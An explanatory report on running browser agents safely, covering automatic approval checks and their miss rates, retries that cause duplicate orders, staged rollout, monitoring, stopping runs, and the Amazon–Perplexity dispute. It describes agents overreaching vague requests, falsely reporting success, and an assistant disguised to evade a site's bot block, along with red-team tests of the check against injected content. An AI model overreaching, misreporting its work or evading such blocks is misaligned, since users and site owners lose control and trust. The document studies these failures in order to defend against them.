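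The check receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of files and web pages. The agent therefore cannot argue for approval, and hostile text on a page does not reach the check. This separation is harder to maintain for a browser agent, because a coding command usually shows what it will do, but a click at (1012, 436) can't be interpreted without a screenshot, and Anthropic's check for Chrome can see the latest one.

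| Test of the check for the coding agent | Actions | Error rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions wrongly blocked | 10,000 | 0.4 |
| Real actions beyond the user's request, wrongly allowed | 52 | 17 |
| Artificial attempts to leak data, wrongly allowed | 1,000 | 5.7 |

The 17% figure comes from few cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but counted a vague request as permission. In one case, it treated "Clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) as consent to overwrite the project's history. Similarly, a shopper who writes "sort out my last order" has not agreed to cancel it.

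False alarms cause little disruption, because the agent receives the reason for the block and usually finds another way to proceed. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software requests human input. If nobody is available to respond, it ends the run.

In the experiment with paid testers, the automatic check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%), while people had caught 13.6%. People caught only six that the check had allowed, so using both would have raised the total to 943. Anthropic also examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of these sessions with manual approval and 2.4% with the automatic check. Users had chosen their own settings, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

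The check misses more in harder tests. When Apollo Research, a safety testing company, attacked it with artificial examples, the miss rate was 12% before Anthropic strengthened the check and 7% afterwards. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarizes an outside test with 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios, in which the miss rate was 81%. Many of the risky changes in that test were file edits that never reached the check.

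All of these figures come from coding agents. They are good evidence for replacing routine requests, but weak evidence for removing every request. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Of the 16 participants in *Options, Not Clicks*, 14 said they would use such a mode only for low-stakes tasks. An agent that handles returns could use an automatic check while it reads orders and fills in forms, and ask a person once, with full details, before it submits a large refund. That person would see far fewer requests and have more reason to read each one.

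### Drafts, delays and undo

A draft lets a person review the actual result instead of the agent's description of it. Operator could write an email, leave it open in the user's mailbox and ask whether to send it, so the user could see the recipient and every word. A shop could similarly have its agent queue refunds for a member of staff to read and then release.

A delay gives someone time to catch a mistake after the agent has finished. If the shop holds every refund for an hour, a verifier can compare each one with the customer's request and cancel any that don't match. The delay is useless if nobody checks during that hour. A site that displays "Refund issued" during the wait may also mislead both the agent and the customer.

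Actions are easiest to undo when the harness saves the original state first. For example, before Operator removed labels from a batch of emails, the harness could have saved a list of the emails and their labels, and a program could later have used it to restore the labels. The same method works for an edited address or a canceled calendar event, as long as nobody has changed the record in the meantime.

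Restoring a record doesn't always undo every effect of changing it. For example, restoring a canceled calendar event doesn't withdraw the cancellation notices sent to guests. Users may also have limited time to undo an action, such as canceling an order before the shop packs it. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that permission requests should show whether the user can undo an action. For a purchase, the request could include the cancellation deadline, such as "You can cancel this order free of charge until 6 p.m."

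### When a retry places a second order

Confirmations do little to prevent duplicate orders, because the person did approve the purchase. Suppose a user approves an order for one jacket.

1. The agent clicks "Place order".
2. The server stores order 2041 and charges the card.
3. The connection fails before the reply arrives, and the page displays "Something went wrong. Please try again."
4. The agent clicks again.
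5. The server stores order 2042 and charges the card a second time.

If the connection fails in this way for 1% of orders, an agent that always retries will place about ten duplicates for every 1,000 orders. A harness that asks the user before the second click may not help, because the user sees the same error message.

The site's owner can prevent duplicate orders with an idempotency key, a unique key for each order. When the checkout opens, the site creates a random key, such as "k-7f3a", and sends it with every attempt to place that order. When the agent's first click creates order 2041, the server saves the key with it. If the agent clicks again, the server receives the same key, finds the existing order and returns its number without creating another order or charging the card again.

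The key must stay the same for every attempt at the same purchase. If the site creates a new key whenever the page reloads, an agent that refreshes after the error will send a new key and place a second order. The server must also save the key and the order in a single operation. Otherwise, if the agent clicks twice quickly, the server could find the key unused both times. The server should reject a request that reuses a key with different contents, because the agent may have changed the order.

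An agent usually can't add such a key to someone else's site, so after an error it has to reload the order list before it retries. The harness saves the number of the latest order before the first click so that the agent can tell a new order from an older one for the same jacket. If no newer order appears, the server may still be processing the request, so the agent should check again after a few minutes. If the order list is unavailable, the agent should stop and report that it doesn't know whether the order went through.

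The harness can enforce this rule by blocking further clicks on "Place order" after the first one until the agent has loaded the order list. The block should survive a restart, because a new run with the same instruction and no record of the first click would otherwise buy the jacket again.

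## Running agents unattended at scale

Someone who supervises a single return can notice and correct a wrong refund. A large shop may process thousands of returns a day, and if its agent handles them unattended, programs have to find most of the mistakes.

Suppose the agent makes 10,000 runs a day, and 5% of them fail silently, meaning that the agent reports success. A verifier catches 90% of these failures but also flags 5% of the good runs. With these illustrative rates, one day's results are:

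| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed runs | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Good runs | 475 | 9,025 | 9,500 |
| Total | 925 | 9,075 | 10,000 |

Just over half of the alarms are false. Checking them all at five minutes each takes 77 hours, about a day's work for ten people, and 50 failures still go undetected. Results would probably be worse on websites, where VeriCUA's verdicts were much less accurate.

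As the agent improves, a larger share of the alarms are false. With a silent failure rate of 1%, the same verifier raises 90 true alarms and 495 false ones. Staff may then start dismissing alarms without looking, much as users approve permission requests without reading them. Halving the false alarms would save about 20 hours of checking a day, while a verifier that caught every failure would find only ten more.

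Spot checks seldom find the missed failures. In the original example, only about 0.6% of the runs that passed were failures, so someone who reads 100 of those traces has a 42% chance of finding at least one. Spot checks are better at detecting a broken verifier. If the verifier passed everything, 5% of the passed runs would be failures, and a sample of 100 would include at least one 99% of the time.

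Rare events also become routine at this scale. 10,000 runs a day would include about six cases of serious overreach at the rate OpenAI measured in GPT-6 Astra's coding runs.

### Why failures come together

Failures may not be independent, because one change can affect every run. If the shop moves the refund choice to a second page, an agent that skips that page may send every refund to store credit until someone notices. If failures were independent, the shop would have between 450 and 550 of them on about 98% of days.

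Two agents with the same average failure rate can cause very different problems. Suppose each agent processes 10,000 refunds a day for 20 days. One fails on 500 refunds every day, while the other has no failures until the last day, when it fails on all 10,000. A team that can correct 500 refunds a day keeps up with the first agent but needs 20 days to correct the second agent's failures.

A model update can affect every site at once, because a new model may refuse different tasks or respond differently to the same instructions. If the provider allows it, a developer should stay on a fixed version of the model and try the new one on a small share of runs before switching fully. Fifty runs will reveal a complete breakdown, but a modest decline takes more runs to detect. If an update raises the failure rate from 5% to 10%, the increase could be chance in a batch of 100 runs, where about ten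 fail instead of five, but almost certainly not in a batch of 1,000, where about 100 fail instead of 50.

The change that exposes a failure may not be its original cause. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that operate software, distinguishes where a failure becomes visible from where its cause was introduced. For example, a shop might let its agent cancel any order when it only needs to cancel unshipped ones. The extra permission does no harm until a redesign puts shipped and unshipped orders in the same list and the agent cancels a shipped one.

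The verifier can fail along with the agent. If both read the refund method from the same part of the order page, a redesign could make the verifier pass every run. A sudden fall in alarms therefore deserves as much attention as a sudden rise. Retries can also worsen a shared failure, because thousands of agents retrying at once may overload a struggling site. The harness should wait longer after each failure and vary the delay from one run to another.

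### A staged release

In a staged release, the agent makes real changes only after it has worked reliably with less at risk. Huo and colleagues recommend setting acceptance criteria over many runs, then testing complete tasks in a close copy of the live system. They also cite a study of open-source agent projects in which only about 7% to 8% of tests covered qualities such as security, performance and resilience. The test copy should therefore include deliberate faults, such as slow replies and false "Saved" messages.

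A shop might use these stages for its returns agent. The numbers are illustrative.

| Stage | Evidence needed to advance | Event that sends the agent back |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of the site, with faults added | 300 clean runs in a row for each kind of return | Any change to an order that the customer did not request |
| Live site, with the harness blocking the final submission | 300 blocked requests that match what staff would have sent | A wrong item, amount or refund method, or a block by the site |
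| Live site, with a person approving each submission | 300 correct results in the shop's records | A wrong refund, even if the person approved it |
| Live site, with staff reviewing alarms and a random sample | 600 sampled runs without a serious error | A serious error, or twice the usual number of alarms |
| Unattended runs for chosen kinds of return | None, but the agent keeps its place only while daily checks pass | A redesign, a new model, a failed daily check or a serious complaint |

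If 600 sampled runs contain no serious errors, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that the rate of such errors is below 0.5%, compared with 1% for 300 runs. Tests should include less common cases, such as orders paid for with two cards and orders that have partly shipped.

When the harness blocks the final submission, as in ClawBench, the shop stores nothing, so this stage cannot test how the agent handles a false confirmation or an error after the server accepts the request. The supervised stage is the first to test these cases on the live site.

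People often approve requests without checking them, so the shop should use its own records to judge the supervised stage. It can also plant a few requests with known errors and measure how many the supervisors catch.

During the sampled stage, the shop could hold each refund for a day so reviewers can still cancel it. Huo and colleagues advise organizations to decide which of the agent's decisions need review beforehand, which afterwards, and which not at all. The return of a $40 shirt paid for with one card might be suitable for an unattended run. Returns of $2,000 watches might stay in the supervised stage permanently, however well the agent performs.

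How far back the agent goes depends on what changed. A new model could affect every task, so the agent should return to the test copies. If one courier redesigns its website, the agent can go back to running with submissions blocked on that site and continue its other work.

### Monitoring and stopping

The most useful routine check compares the site's actual state with the agent's reports. Each night, a program can list every return that the agent's account created and match each one to a run.

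| The agent reported | The shop's records show | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|
| Jacket returned | No return | False completion |
| Jacket returned | Two returns | A retry after the first request had gone through |
| Refund to the card | Refund to store credit | A misread form |
| Stopped before submitting | A return | A submission that the agent did not notice, or a false report |

The program can't detect whether the agent misunderstood the customer. If the agent misunderstood and returned the raincoat, then reported the return accurately, its report would match the records, so a verifier or a person still has to compare both with the original request. When the agent works on someone else's website, the shop can't query the records directly, but it can use order histories, confirmation emails and card statements.

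Fixed test tasks help developers tell whether the failure rate changed because the agent or the site changed, or because customers are requesting different things. The shop could run the same 20 tasks every morning with a test account. If the agent normally fails 5% of them, an alarm set to go off at four or more failures will do so by chance about once every two months. If the failure rate rises to 20%, the alarm has a 59% chance of going off each day. A complete breakdown will always trigger it, but perhaps not until the next morning, so the shop also needs to monitor live runs.

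Huo and colleagues suggest automatic alerts for unusual sequences of actions, repeated failed steps and reasoning that departs from its usual pattern. They also recommend linking each user complaint to the corresponding trace.

Each run needs limits on steps, time and spending. The developer can base the step and time limits on successful runs, because a limit that is too low ends good work early, as it did in Odysseys. Total spending across all runs also needs a limit. Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost $7.51 per task on ClawBench, so 10,000 runs a day at that rate would cost about $75,000. Even with a refund limit of $100 per run, those 10,000 runs could issue $1 million in wrong refunds a day.

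An automatic stop limits the damage when many runs fail together. With the rates above, the verifier normally flags about 9% of runs. The harness could stop new runs on a site when the verifier has flagged half of the latest 50. If every run began to fail, the stop would trigger after about 25 bad runs. At a steady 10,000 runs a day, that would take less than four minutes, provided the verifier checks each run immediately. If a run lasts ten minutes, about 70 others will be in progress when the stop triggers, so the harness must also block their submissions. The shop can also disable the agent's account in case the harness loses track of a run.

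This stop would miss a smaller increase in failures. If the failure rate rose from 5% to 20%, the verifier would flag about 22% of runs, too few to trigger the stop. A second alarm covering the latest 1,000 runs would easily detect the rise, because the number of flagged runs would go from about 93 to 220.

Somebody has to receive the cases the agent can't finish. That person needs the customer's request, the latest screenshot, a list of what the site has already stored, and the authority to correct those records. Huo and colleagues suggest first trying to recover automatically, for example by having the agent reflect on its error and retry. On a live shop, the harness has to check the records before any retry. If nobody is available, the run should end without submitting anything, and the customer should learn that the return is still pending.

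### Logs and stored screenshots

Besides the trace, the harness should record the versions of the model, instructions and software, the verifier's verdict, any approval, and the identifiers of the records that changed. If 3,000 refunds fail on the same day, the developer can then check whether they all came from one model version or one shop. Huo and colleagues advise indexing traces by task, date and outcome, and keeping them at least until the rollout is complete.

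Keeping complete traces creates a privacy risk, because a screenshot captures everything on the page. An order page may show a customer's address and phone number, and an inbox may show messages from people who have nothing to do with the task. At 30 screenshots per run, 10,000 daily runs produce 300,000 images a day and 27 million in 90 days. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires organizations to limit personal data to what they need for a stated purpose and to keep it no longer than necessary.

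The shop could delete most screenshots from successful runs after a few days and keep the ones taken just before and after submission. For flagged runs, it could keep the full set for longer and restrict who can open it. Blurring personal details also helps, but it can hide that the agent entered the wrong address. The harness can compare the address with the order before blurring it and save only whether they matched.

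When the model runs on another company's servers, the harness sends the screenshots there. That company may keep copies, so the shop's deletion rules need to cover it too.

### Official guidance

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. The framework is voluntary and covers all kinds of AI systems, so it doesn't set a maximum failure rate for browser agents. It recommends that organizations test systems before release and regularly afterwards, monitor them in use, and plan for incidents and recovery. It also recommends making someone responsible for overriding or shutting down a system that behaves outside its intended use. For the returns agent, the shop should name the people who can stop all its runs and make sure the stop works.

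In January 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked the public for advice on securing AI agents, including ways to limit and monitor what an agent can access.

### When to replace the browser

If a shop owns its returns system, a model could read each customer's message and pass the order number, item and refund method to the shop's API. The shop then doesn't need an agent to click through its pages 10,000 times a day. The server can reject invalid requests and use an idempotency key to avoid processing the same request twice. A browser agent is still useful for a courier's website that has no API.

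Code is also cheaper, as the office tests showed, and it is often faster. In *Internal APIs Are All You Need*, Tham, Garcia and Hahn (2026) looked up information on 94 live websites, first with browser automation and then by calling the interfaces that the sites' own pages use. Browser automation took 3,404 milliseconds on average, and calling the interfaces took 950 milliseconds once the researchers' software had found and saved them. The comparison covered only lookups, and the lead author works for the company that makes the software. The researchers also estimated that each browser needs about 500 megabytes of memory, so 1,000 simultaneous runs would need about 500 gigabytes.

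These interfaces can change too. Tham and colleagues' software retests saved interfaces every six hours by sending read-only requests and checking whether the replies still have the expected fields. Site owners built these interfaces for their own pages and may not want other companies' agents to call them. With an official API, the owner sets the terms and usually requires registration, so the developer knows whether the owner allows the agent.

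A fixed script can operate a browser without a model when the steps never vary. If a redesign removes the button it needs, the script stops with an error, whereas an agent may press a different one. The script can still do the wrong thing if the button stays but its effect changes. The shop could use scripts for standard returns and an agent for the exceptions.

### Whether the site allows agents

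Websites use bot detection to identify and block automated visitors, and many restrict them in their terms of use. A site can therefore block or prohibit an agent even when it follows its user's instructions perfectly. *Amazon v. Perplexity* is a dispute over who decides whether an agent may use a site.

Perplexity's Comet is a browser with an AI assistant that can shop on Amazon through the user's account. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that its AI products could not use the store. Amazon could have blocked the assistant if it had identified itself in the text that a browser sends to name its software, but Perplexity declined to have it do so. Amazon alleges that it put up a technical barrier on August 19, 2025, and that Perplexity released an update to evade it within 24 hours, according to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity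 over covert AI agent access to marketplace*. In October, Amazon told Perplexity to stop disguising Comet as Google Chrome (*Demand to Cease and Desist*, 2025). Amazon sued in November under US and California computer-crime laws.

In March 2026, a district court ordered Perplexity to keep its assistant out of Amazon accounts, but the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals vacated that order on August 4. The Ninth Circuit is the first federal appeals court to consider how the main anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, applies to AI agents, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026).

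The ruling depended on how Comet works. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the assistant takes screenshots on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. The court held that the law applies to a person who enters a computer system, and that in this case the user entered the system, using the assistant as a tool.

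Perplexity compared its shopping assistant to Apple's Safari browser filling in an address at checkout, according to *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026). Amazon replied that an agent does far more than display pages, and that Perplexity itself had likened the assistant to an efficient human shopper. The court did not choose between these comparisons.

Amazon asked for a rehearing, arguing that site owners are best placed to guard against harm from agents, according to MLex's *Amazon asks US appeals court to revisit case against Perplexity AI* (2026). The court left its ruling in place on September 10, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports. On September 21, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law. It also alleges that Perplexity's own servers contradicted something the company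 told the appeals court, according to Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*. New evidence about those servers could matter a great deal because the court based its ruling on what they do.

The ruling gives limited protection to a company that runs agents unattended. It concerned a temporary order and did not finally decide the case. Cooley notes that the court left contract claims open, and that an AI company may still be liable if its own servers contact the website or its agent has more autonomy. Unattended agents often use a cloud browser, which contacts websites without going through the user's computer.

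A site can also block an agent without going to court. In September 2026, Meta launched Muse, an assistant that could shop on Amazon for its users. Amazon asked Meta to remove its store from Muse, but Meta declined. Amazon began blocking Muse on the evening of September 20. Constantin reports that Amazon told users in a pop-up that an unauthorized AI agent violated the conditions they had agreed to. Amazon's reasons were security, privacy and transparency, according to Bishop (2026) in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*.

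According to Amazon, the missing safeguards were the store's consent and a way to identify the agent. Amazon also complained that Muse appeared to capture and store customers' login details. Meta had said at launch that it keeps such details in secure storage, where the agent cannot access them. Both statements could be true, because a service can store passwords without exposing them to the model, as 1Password for Claude does.

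The block was a shared failure that no test of the model's skill could have predicted. At least users knew from the pop-up that Muse could not complete their purchases. An unattended agent that encounters such a message should stop all its runs on that site and hand the unfinished tasks to a person. Disguising itself to regain access would be overreach and could cause its users to breach their own agreements with the site.
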